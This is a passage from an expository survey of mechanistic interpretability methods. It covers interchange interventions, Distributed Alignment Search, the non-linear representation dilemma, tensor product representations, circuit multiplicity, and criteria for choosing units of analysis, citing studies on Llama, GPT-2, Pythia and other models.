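| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | No |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Base, with neuron 1 from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | No |
| Base, with the first bit's direction from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | Yes |

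The last row uses a direction that runs across both neurons, (0.94, 0.34), which is how the network represents a 1 in the first position. To swap a variable stored along one or more perpendicular directions of length 1, we put the directions in the columns of a matrix *R* and compute

new activations = base + *R* *R*ᵀ(source − base)

This replaces the base's values along those directions and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. In the example, source − base is (0.94, 0.34), which lies entirely along the chosen direction, so we add all of it.

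Only one of the 16 possible swaps of neuron 1 gives the wrong answer, so the neuron has an IIA of 94% even though it is the wrong unit. A network that always answered "no" would score 75%. An IIA therefore means little unless we know how well a wrong alignment would do on the same task.

Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. It leaves the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust a rotation until swaps along the chosen directions give the outputs that the proposed algorithm would produce. The researcher still chooses the layer and the number of directions for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes an extension, Boundless DAS, that also learns the number of directions.

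Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on small networks that take two pairs of objects and classify whether both pairs contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. They compared three algorithms that all solve the task. The first computes whether the objects in each pair are equal, then compares the two results. The second computes equality as an intermediate step only for the left pair, and the third stores the identity of the first object until the final step. In the first layer of a 16-neuron network, the best IIAs were 1.00, 0.90 and 0.52 respectively, where chance is 0.50. When they searched through groups of neurons instead of directions, the first algorithm reached only 0.60.

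A perfect score still doesn't show that a unit is indivisible. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, the researchers also found directions with an IIA of 1.00 for whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "vehicle". But a second search split this representation almost perfectly (an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98) into the identities of the two words. The model had stored the two words' identities together, and these determine whether one implies the other. The same test failed to extract the first object's identity from the small network's representation of equality (an IIA of 0.51), so that network does seem to represent equality itself.

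### How Llama adds months

A language model could use at least two algorithms to work out what month comes six months after August. Language models represent months in a circle, so it might move six steps around that circle. Or it might convert August to 8, add 6 to get 14 and convert 14 to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) tested these possibilities in Llama 3.1 8B, using months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. For additions of up to one full cycle, the model is right 82% of the time on months, 92% on weekdays and 97% on hours.

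They first used DAS to find where the model stores each input. For example, swapping the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps worked more than 95% of the time for both inputs in all three cyclic tasks, using 8 directions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours. Just after that MLP, the IIA for the month fell by about 80 points, and the result of the calculation could now be swapped. This happened in the same layer for ordinary addition, which suggests that all four tasks share a mechanism.

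Feucht and colleagues then distinguished the two algorithms by copying intermediate results between tasks. If the model moves around the circle, totals of 9 and 21 both become September, and the model never represents the larger total. If it adds ordinary numbers, copying those totals into an addition prompt should produce 9 and 21 respectively. The model did keep such totals distinct. Copying from "six months after August" made it more likely to answer 14, though it sometimes answered 114 instead. Across the months prompts, more than 60% of swaps gave the expected sum if we count answers that were too large by exactly 100, and none produced a month. Swaps in the other direction, from addition to months, weekdays or hours, gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

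These results are more persuasive than a high IIA within one task, because the researchers trained the directions separately for each task. They also help explain the model's mistakes. When the model answered a months question wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the swaps recovered the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, the addition had worked but the conversion back to a month had failed.

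Feucht and colleagues' search for directions eventually led them back to neurons. They identified 28 in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP, that take part in addition across all four tasks. These neurons form separate clusters that track the sum in cycles of different lengths, such as 2, 5 and 10. A neuron that follows a cycle of 10 treats 4 and 14 alike. To test the cycles, the researchers learned directions for them from ordinary addition and used these to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. This worked, but they had to make the features ten times stronger than normal, and they suggest that these features alone may not fully override the computation in later layers.

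### What the theory leaves to the researcher

On this approach, a choice of units is an empirical hypothesis. If we claim that eight directions in layer 18 hold the month, we are predicting the results of thousands of possible swaps, any of which could prove us wrong. Geiger and colleagues argue that neural networks are unusually good subjects for these tests because researchers can measure and change every variable exactly, which nobody can do with a brain, an economy or the weather. If the results don't match the predictions, we should reject the proposed units or the algorithm, even if they seemed sensible.

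However, the theory doesn't specify which algorithm to propose. Geiger, Lu and colleagues suggest taking candidates from linguistics and cognitive science, which works best for tasks people already understand. In the addition example, if the network used *x* + *z*, a researcher who thought only of *x* + *y* would get a low IIA and learn that the hypothesis was wrong, but not which alternative was right. A high IIA doesn't rule out rival algorithms either. Researchers who enumerated them in tiny networks found that many could fit the same network.

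DAS also makes a failed test harder to interpret. When researchers had to name the neurons in advance, a failed swap was evidence against those neurons. DAS searches for the directions that make the algorithm fit best, so a failure could mean that the algorithm is wrong, that the researcher looked in the wrong layer, or that the variable isn't stored along straight directions. Allowing more flexible mappings would address the last possibility but create a worse problem.

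### When any mapping is allowed

Causal abstraction does not itself require a variable to lie along straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such restriction, we can align any algorithm for a task with any network that performs it, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as finite texts can.
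- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some set of activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable in practice, though some networks violate the second or third. The theorem covers swaps that use values from actual inputs, the kind researchers normally use in these tests.

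The addition example shows roughly why the theorem holds. Each layer retains enough information to identify the whole input, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can assign the label "*S* = 3, *z* = 3" to the activations for (1, 2, 3). The swap changes this label to "*S* = 9, *z* = 3". The mapping then converts the new label into a set of activations that makes the network output 12, which the third assumption guarantees exists. The network passes the test even if it never computes *x* + *y*, because the mapping does the addition.

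Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find mappings that fit almost as well as these. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network and repeated the task with two pairs of objects. Ordinary DAS found the equality variables easily in early layers but not in the third. With the more flexible mapping, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. Even in a network with random weights, the most flexible mapping reached an IIA above 80%.

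They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary. The proposed algorithm works out the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the right one. Flexible mappings achieved an IIA of 100% in randomly initialised models of every size, and could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because a network that can't do the task violates its fifth assumption.

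The algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed at about 50% with every kind of mapping. The theorem guarantees that a perfect alignment exists, but not that it can be found from limited data. Further experiments suggested that the search failed because the reversible network was too small.

The obvious fix is to restrict the mappings. Rotations are a natural choice because they can't carry out a complicated calculation themselves. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA with rotations rose over training roughly as the model learned the task, while the IIA with the most flexible mapping was almost perfect from the start. But if we use only rotations, we assume that networks store variables along straight directions, and we will miss any variable stored in another way.

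*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the same problem in neuroscience, where researchers often use linear regression to map brain activity to the variables of a computer model. Critics disagree about whether arbitrary linear mappings are too permissive or too restrictive. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use nonlinear representations, but as of August 2025, no nonlinear causal variable was known in a pretrained large language model. This somewhat supports using rotations for language models, although most researchers had been looking with linear methods.

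Rotations don't remove the problem completely either. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to random networks, it failed in small ones, but IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A large layer contains so many directions that some will have the desired effect by chance. It makes sense to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and see how much lower the IIA is, much as Filan and colleagues compared their clusters with those in shuffled networks.

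Another safeguard is to test the mapping on unfamiliar examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the IIA was low. The mapping had learned to handle the particular names it was trained on rather than the model's general way of handling names. They conclude that generalisation should be central to these tests, but say they have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow for a higher score.

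### Roles and fillers

Some algorithms need a kind of unit that a list of directions doesn't provide. Suppose a model represents "cats chase dogs" by adding a vector for each word. "Dogs chase cats" then has the same representation, because addition ignores order. To tell the two sentences apart, the model also has to connect each word with its position. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

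McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, start from the tensor product representation, a solution that their coauthor Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. Each item (a filler) and each position (a role) has a vector. Multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector gives a matrix for the pair, and the representation is the sum of these matrices.

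For example, let "cats" be (1, 2), "dogs" be (3, 1), the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, we get:

| Sentence | Sum of the word vectors | First row of the matrix | Second row of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (4, 3) | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | (4, 3) | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

Multiplying the first matrix by the subject role (1, 0) gives back (1, 2), so we can recover the subject. This works exactly if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. The numbers needn't look this tidy in a real network. McCoy and colleagues therefore allow a final linear transformation *W* and a constant *b*:

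representation = *W*(filler₁ ⊗ role₁ + filler₂ ⊗ role₂ + …) + *b*

Here ⊗ is the multiplication just described. The units are the fillers and roles, and the equation specifies how they combine. A dictionary could instead give each word-role pair, such as "cats as subject" or "cats as object", its own direction, but 10,000 words in 10 roles would require 100,000 directions, while the tensor product requires 10,010 vectors. This resembles the choice between six latents for colours and shapes and nine for coloured shapes, except that fillers and roles combine by multiplication instead of addition.

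To test whether networks use this structure, McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER, which they first applied to recurrent networks in 2019. They train the vectors in the equation, along with *W* and *b*, to reproduce a network's internal representations as closely as possible. They then replace the network's representation with the one from the equation and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right output. This test is stricter than using a probe to recover the words, because the later layers must be able to use the substitute.

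Their introductory example is a network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half compresses the list into a single vector, and the other half produces the reversed list from that vector. All ten copies they trained scored 100% on new lists. The wider study covered three classes of network on artificial tasks and seven language models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B. They studied GPT-OSS 20B most closely, using arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They report that replacing the representations changed the networks' behaviour little or not at all.

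A flexible fit could succeed without finding the network's own structure, so the researchers ran two further tests. In the first, they edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the subject-adjective role to the object-adjective role. The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In the second, they fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. An equation that only stored a vector for each word in each position would have had no vector for "scientist" as subject. Sutter and colleagues' mapping failed this kind of test when the names changed.

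The researcher still has to propose the roles, and different proposals can fit the same data. If every list has three letters, "third from the left" and "first from the right" are always the same letter, so no experiment on those lists can distinguish the two roles. Adding a list of four letters distinguishes them, just as the source (2, 4, 7) distinguished the possible intermediate sums.

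## Whether there is one correct division

If a better test could always decide between rival proposals, as the four-letter list does, a network would have one correct division, and methods would differ only in how well they find it. People who doubt this may be making any of three claims:

- A network has no division until someone chooses a criterion.
- Several divisions may satisfy the same criterion.
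- No division is correct regardless of its purpose.

Route planning shows how these differ. Nobody can name the best route between two cities before deciding whether to minimise distance or time. Once we choose distance, two routes may still be equally short. A cyclist and a lorry driver may also have good reasons to use different criteria, in which case no route is best for everyone.

Watanabe's and Kleinberg's theorems strongly suggest that we need a criterion for choosing a division. But a criterion might pick out exactly one division, and one criterion might deserve priority because it identifies the parts the network actually uses.

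### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

If a network is small enough, researchers can list every candidate explanation and count how many satisfy a criterion. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for multi-layer perceptrons trained on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are bits. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and learned XOR, which outputs 1 if two bits differ. (The toy transformer from the first section computes the same function.)

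They tried two strategies. In the circuit-first strategy, they ran each possible subnetwork by itself and called it a perfect circuit if it always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate, such as AND, that matched its activations. In the algorithm-first strategy, they wrote XOR as a combination of simpler gates and searched for neurons that held the intermediate values, requiring an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

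| Strategy | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit-first | Perfect circuits | 85 |
| Circuit-first | Average interpretations per circuit | 535.8 |
| Circuit-first | Total interpretations | 45,543 |
| Algorithm-first | Algorithms that fit, out of two tested | 2 |
| Algorithm-first | Ways to match those algorithms to neurons | 159 |

A circuit from another XOR network shows where the multiple interpretations come from. One of its neurons is most active when both bits are 0 and least active when both are 1. A logic gate outputs only 0 or 1, so to treat the neuron as a gate we need a cut-off above which its activation counts as 1.

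| Input bits | Neuron's activation | Value with cut-off −0.003 | Value with cut-off 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | High | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | Medium | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | Low | 0 | 0 |
| Meaning | | "Not both are 1" | "Neither is 1" |

A second neuron in the same layer has the same ambiguity. The circuit has 24 interpretations. Half assign "not both" to the first neuron and "neither" to the second, and the other half do the reverse.

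Some of these interpretations are nearly the same. Two of the 24 differ only in the gate they assign to the output neuron, and those gates disagree only about a combination of values that never occurs when the circuit runs normally. The algorithm-first results for this network also include near-duplicates. Four of 56 possible formulas fit the network, but two of them differ only in which value they call 1, and the other two add a redundant step. All four amount to "at least one bit is 1, but not both". The remaining ambiguity is about location, because either of two neurons can stand for "at least one bit is 1". Counts like these would mean more if researchers first merged equivalent explanations. Sun and Toneva propose a formal criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent.

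### Larger networks and better training

When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the researchers skipped circuits that used most of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons.

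By contrast, networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations each, though there was no clear further decline after four gates. This may be because a network that learns more tasks has less spare capacity.

Other changes to training helped less. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fit, but not the number of places where each one fit. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations, so imperfect training can't be the only cause.

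A single counterexample, even in a tiny network, shows that these criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, but it can't show how common the problem is in language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so researchers have few chances to tell rival explanations apart, whereas a language model's behaviour on varied text could rule out many more. Language models also learn a huge number of tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations, but their far larger size might increase it.

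In a step towards realistic data, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. Each still works when attached to the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many.

### Subsets of neurons in language models

The AI company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons in such a group are necessary and whether other neurons could do the same job.

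The main experiment used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question that a model could answer, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer "flips" if the model then prefers Simba to Scar. Twelve neurons have only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one.

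| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Questions where all 12 neurons flip the answer | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Questions where 12 random neurons flip it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest subset that flips it | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each flip it | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

So the full group is rarely necessary, and often no particular neuron in it is either. But this doesn't show that the model has two separate mechanisms for the same answer. Suppose the model prefers Scar by a margin of 3, and each of four neurons lowers the margin by 2. Any two neurons flip the answer, so neurons 1 and 2 are enough, and so are neurons 3 and 4. If the margin is 5, flipping the answer takes three neurons, and any two sets of three overlap. The four neurons work the same way in both cases,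 but only in the first can two non-overlapping sets each flip the answer.

The data fit this explanation fairly well. The effect of a subset was close to a scaled sum of its neurons' individual effects, and separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. (Yavuz chose that cut-off after looking at some of the results.)

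The groups transferred to rewordings of the same question, where the subsets ranked in almost the same order by strength. They hardly transferred to other two-step questions. A typical group lowered the margin by 152% to 189% on its own question, depending on the model, but by only 9% to 18% on others.

Good transfer can also be misleading. In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero lowered the margin by 27%, and by 24% on new questions. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on these neurons, but the experiment gave no evidence that they carried information about a particular city.

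This was a small study, and its results concern only the 12 neurons selected for each question. A subset that seems indispensable within that group might have a substitute elsewhere in the model.

### Many circuits for one task

Searches over a whole model find even more variety. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits in GPT-2 that complete sentences like the one about John and Mary. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each produced the right name every time, even with all other edges set to zero. They shared only 96 edges, while two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46.

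Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has no unique mechanism, but some of their other results make this less clear. Across 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, but those 11 edges alone were enough to get more than 90% of the sentences right, which looks like a common core. When the researchers excluded the three most important of these edges, they could no longer find an accurate circuit for the whole task. They could still find a separate one for each order of the two names, so even these edges are not needed for every version of the task. This fits an argument in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) that a model may use different mechanisms for examples that researchers group under one label.

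The variety among circuits also depends on the test they must pass, and choosing the right name over the wrong one is a loose test. When Chen and colleagues used another search method and required circuits to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap between two runs rose from 6% to 34%. Some of the variety therefore comes from using such a loose test, though 34% is still far from agreement.

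Different sets of edges may also perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that circuits with different structures in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters are functionally interchangeable. If so, the list of edges isn't unique, but a coarser description of what they do might be.

### The case for natural joints

None of this rules out a correct division, and someone who believes in one can reply that the criteria are too weak. Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim as "carving neural networks at their joints". The metaphor comes from Plato, who compared good classification to cutting up an animal where its parts naturally meet.

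The best experimental support for a single correct division comes from toy models with known parts. Parameter decomposition, for example, recovered five features stored in two dimensions without the number of features being specified in advance. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that components meeting all their requirements would be strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, provided we accept, as a philosophical matter, that such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks. This condition matters because success on a toy model shows that a method can find such mechanisms where they exist, not that a language model has any. Even on toy models, Bushnaq and colleagues found that the stochastic version of parameter decomposition gave results that varied with the random seed for some two- and three-layer networks.

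A mathematical argument comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. (Kleinberg also proved the impossibility theorem for clustering.) They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most *K* directions from a dictionary of *M*. They also assume that the directions are distinct enough for us to recover the features, and that any *K* features can occur together at varying strengths. They then prove three things about any other dictionary that describes the activations exactly and whose directions are equally distinct:

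- It can't use fewer than *K* directions at a time.
- If it has fewer than *M* directions in total, it sometimes needs at least 2*K* at once.
- If it matches the original in both *M* and *K*, it is the same dictionary.

The earlier example of coloured shapes, where nine latents could replace six, doesn't contradict this theorem. No shape was both red and blue, and the colours didn't vary in strength, so the example doesn't meet the theorem's assumption about combinations.

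The theorem doesn't show that such a dictionary exists, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that its strong conclusion could be a reason to doubt the assumptions. They therefore derived predictions and tested them on two models that turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents, compared with at most 15% for directions from principal component analysis. Some broad latents disappeared as dictionaries grew but returned in still larger ones, which simple feature splitting wouldn't predict.

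These results are hard to explain if an SAE's latents are arbitrary. But all the dictionaries came from the same kind of method, so a shared bias could produce some of the agreement. The instability between seeds in other studies also still needs an explanation.

Bushnaq and colleagues themselves doubt that there is a single set of true mechanisms, partly because many different weights can solve the same task. But each set of weights could still have its own unique division. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 recurrent networks all learned to track perfectly whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s. By the study's threshold, the smallest sufficient circuit had two hidden units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This variation between networks is compatible with one correct division for each of them.

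### The case for many divisions

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, criticise the search for the "One True Decomposition". They defend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models suited to different aims. In biology, we can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event when studying a brain circuit, then explain that firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both accounts describe mechanisms, and neither is more real than the other. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only if we assume that one dictionary size must be correct.

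The biological example shows that no single level of detail is privileged, but there could still be natural divisions at each level. Cells fit inside organs, so a correct list of cells doesn't conflict with a correct list of organs. The case for pluralism is stronger when groups overlap without one fitting inside the other, as Lange and colleagues' upstream and downstream groups do. Someone who wants to know what information a layer contains has reason to group neurons by what activates them, while someone who wants to change the output has reason to group them by their effects.

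Some divisions are still better than others. Williams and colleagues would judge divisions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and a division can fail all three tests. The counts from tiny networks don't establish pluralism either, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and the method of simplification fixed. Their rival explanations show that several explanations can satisfy the same criterion equally well, not that different purposes need different divisions. They mention a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe a system in different terms but predict the same results.

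### Evidence that could decide between them

If SAEs, parameter decomposition and circuit searches kept finding the same parts, across random seeds and in separately trained networks, that would be evidence for a natural division, because the simplest explanation would be that the parts are really there. The methods would need different assumptions, to rule out a shared bias as the cause. Agreement should also increase as criteria become stricter, as it did when Chen and colleagues required circuits to match all of the model's probabilities.

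Evidence that the best units consistently depend on the purpose would favour pluralism. For example, the best units for detecting a topic might differ from the best units for editing the model's stored information about it. That difference would need to be the same in every model and with every seed, and to persist as methods improve. Getting different units from two seeds of one method is not evidence of this kind, because the purpose was the same both times.

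The evidence is mixed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied five language models and found that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs are consistent but look much alike for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but not consistent. The choice between these units therefore depends on whether a researcher cares more about consistency or about what sets a task apart. Pluralists would expect this, although a unit the study didn't test might do well on both.

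*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same across training and model sizes while the components implementing it changed. It compares this with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that SAEs with different seeds learn different latents but similar subspaces. If these patterns hold more widely, there may be a correct answer about which algorithm a network runs or which subspace it uses, but not about which heads or latents to list as its parts.

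## Criteria for choosing a unit, and how the units compare

Researchers can't wait to learn whether a network has one correct division before they choose a unit. They choose by criteria instead, and a single criterion will accept useless divisions, such as these two:

| | Whole network as one part | One part for each known input |
|---|---|---|
| Output on known inputs | Exactly right | Exactly right |
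| Parts in use on each input | 1 | 1 |
| Output on new inputs | Exactly right | None, because no part covers them |
| What we learn about how the network works | Nothing | Nothing |

Treating the whole network as a single unit is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. Using a separate part for each input is as sparse as possible, but the parts don't generalise. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the units that researchers use, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) want explanations that cover the most general effects with the fewest causes. They also require the causes to be non-trivial, because otherwise the whole network would count as the best explanation.

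### Faithfulness and completeness

A division is faithful if it reproduces what the network does. For circuits, the usual measure is the share of the model's preference for the right answer that remains when only the circuit runs normally, which is the measure Hanna and colleagues used. But some researchers use "faithful" when they are looking for the parts that help with a task, and others use it when they want a circuit that behaves like the model, including its mistakes.

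Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, score these aims separately. They build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. The area under the curve is large if the circuits do the task well. The area between the curve and 1 is small if they match the model. With only three sizes, two imaginary methods might compare like this:

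| | No connections | Half | All | Area under the curve | Area between the curve and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Method B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Method A's half-size circuit scores 1.2 because it omits connections that push the model towards the wrong answer. Method A therefore does better than method B on the first area and worse on the second.

Faithfulness favours large circuits. It also favours parts that already exist in the network, since an SAE or a learned direction adds parameters that aren't in the network.

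A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the network relies on. If either of two heads can supply a name, a circuit with only one of them gives the right answer every time, but a complete circuit would include both. We can test for completeness by removing the circuit from the full model and checking whether the behaviour disappears. In this example the behaviour would remain, because the other head would still supply the name. But any circuit becomes complete if we keep adding parts, relevant or not. In the 2024 version of their survey, Mueller and colleagues therefore list minimality, the absence of superfluous parts, as a separate requirement.

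### Short descriptions and separate effects

Description length can be measured in bits, but circuit studies usually count parts or connections. The MIB researchers also count fractions of connections, so that they can compare circuits made of different units. For example, if an MLP feeds 40 later parts and a circuit includes a quarter of the MLP's neurons, that counts as 40 × 1/4 = 10 connections.

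Counting this way favours fine units, because a researcher who needs only two of a head's connections doesn't have to count the rest. A decomposition with one part per input scores very well if we count only the parts in use and ignore the length of the full list. Even a count that includes the full list depends on the code, as the coloured shapes showed.

Separability under intervention means that changing one part changes one thing. MIB tests this using facts about cities from a dataset called RAVEL. As in the editing test that moved Paris to Japan, changing one attribute, such as the continent, should leave the others alone. Half of the test prompts ask about the changed attribute and half don't. Swapping a part that holds everything about the city therefore gets roughly the first half right, and swapping a part that does nothing gets roughly the second half right. Swapping the whole activation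 vector in Gemma 2 2B scored between 45% and 49% on average across layers.

This criterion favours narrow units, such as single directions, but it only detects side effects that someone tests for. A direction that encoded both a city's continent and its climate would meet it if none of the test prompts were about climate.

### Stability, readability and cost

Stability is easy to measure by repeating a method with another random seed and matching the parts. Neurons and heads are perfectly stable because we can identify them without training anything, so they are the same on every run. But a bad division can also be stable. If we put neurons 1 to 100 in one group and neurons 101 to 200 in the next, we get identical groups every time.

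To test readability, researchers usually ask a person or a language model to describe a part, then check how well the description predicts when the part is active. A latent described as "dates" might be active on only a few dates, and it might also be active on prices. Mueller and colleagues cite work showing that descriptions of model components often have both faults, and they consider readability the hardest criterion to quantify. SAE latents tend to be more readable than neurons. Arbitrary directions can also pass if the test is only whether the description sounds plausible.

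The amount of computation depends on how many candidates there are and how we search them. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the language localizer study has 131,072 units at the outputs of its layers. Patching them one at a time takes 131,072 runs for each pair of prompts, and patching every possible group is infeasible. Attribution patching needs only a few runs, but its estimates can be badly wrong. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slopes at several points between the two inputs instead of using the slope at just one. With five points, one version takes about five runs, while another, which handles each of the 32 layers separately, takes about 160.

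Layers and heads suit a project with little time or compute, and an arbitrary grouping takes no work to set up. SAEs take much more, because someone has to train them and label their latents, and may have to do both again after fine-tuning the model.

### Success at the intended use

The most practical criterion is whether the unit works for a given task, such as detecting a topic, changing a fact or predicting a failure. We can measure this on new examples without deciding what the network's true parts are. But a division can meet this criterion without teaching us anything. For instance, fine-tuning every parameter may be the most effective way to make an edit, but it treats the whole network as one part. Mueller and colleagues warn that such an edit may have side effects and may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs. They also cite evidence that the best place to edit a fact is not always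 where the model seems to store it.

Sensible divisions also involve trade-offs among these criteria. A latent for French legal text is more selective than one for French, but it misses French recipes. Training a direction to represent one concept makes it easier to interpret, but may add something the network never had. VPD held up better than transcoders when test conditions changed, but ordinary transcoders agreed better across seeds. Someone who ranks stability across seeds first would therefore choose ordinary transcoders, unlike Bushnaq and colleagues, who chose VPD.

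We can still reject a unit if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The remaining units, known as the Pareto frontier, are compromises, and the choice among them depends on what the analysis is for.

### Which units suit which goals

The survey by Mueller and colleagues organises the field by unit. They call the units mediators, because the input affects the output through them. The main kinds are:

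| Unit | Strengths | Weaknesses | Usual ways to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers, attention blocks and MLPs | Few enough to test them all | Hold too much to explain a behaviour | Test each one, or train probes |
| Neurons, heads and groups of them | Already part of the network and countable | Often polysemantic, with too many groups to test | Test each one, or learn which to include |
| Directions and subspaces | Precise and often readable | Infinitely many, and training may add things the network lacks | Probes, DAS or SAEs |

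Coarse units explain little. For example, all the information in the model has to pass through each whole layer, so if we replace a layer's entire output with its output for another text, the model behaves exactly as if it had received the other text. This happens whatever the layer does, so we learn nothing about the layer's function from the experiment.

The methods for finding directions differ in how much the researcher has to guess beforehand. Probes need a labelled concept and DAS needs a proposed algorithm, so both can miss what the network represents. For example, researchers who trained a transformer to play the board game Othello looked for a representation of which squares held black or white pieces. Others later found that the model divides the pieces into "mine" and "the opponent's", and the colour that counts as "mine" changes every turn. SAEs and clustering don't need such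 a guess, but the parts they return may not affect the model's behaviour, so researchers have to test that separately.

Mueller and colleagues match units to three goals.

- To explain a behaviour without a prior theory, they would start with directions from an unsupervised method such as an SAE. Readability matters most here.
- To check a theory, they would use subspaces found by a method like DAS. The parts needn't be readable on their own, because the theory already says what they should mean.
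- To locate or edit a behaviour, they would test neurons, heads or whole layers. It may not matter what the parts mean as long as the change works and has few side effects.

They present these as hypotheses based on recent evidence. For the first goal, they rely partly on work by Marks and colleagues, who found that circuits of SAE latents reproduced behaviour better with fewer parts than circuits of neurons did. That is a good reason to try latents first, but it isn't evidence that they are better for the other goals.

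### Circuits in the benchmark

Most studies use their own tests, so their scores are hard to compare. MIB fixes the tasks, the models and the pairs of inputs used for patching. It uses four language models with up to 8 billion parameters, and its tasks are completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions that contain their own answers, and school science questions. It also has a private test set, which for the John-and-Mary task contains names and objects that appear in none of the public examples.

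Half of the benchmark compares circuits. The table gives the area between the faithfulness curve and 1 for Llama 3.1 8B, so lower is better. Both kinds of circuit come from attribution patching with integrated gradients.

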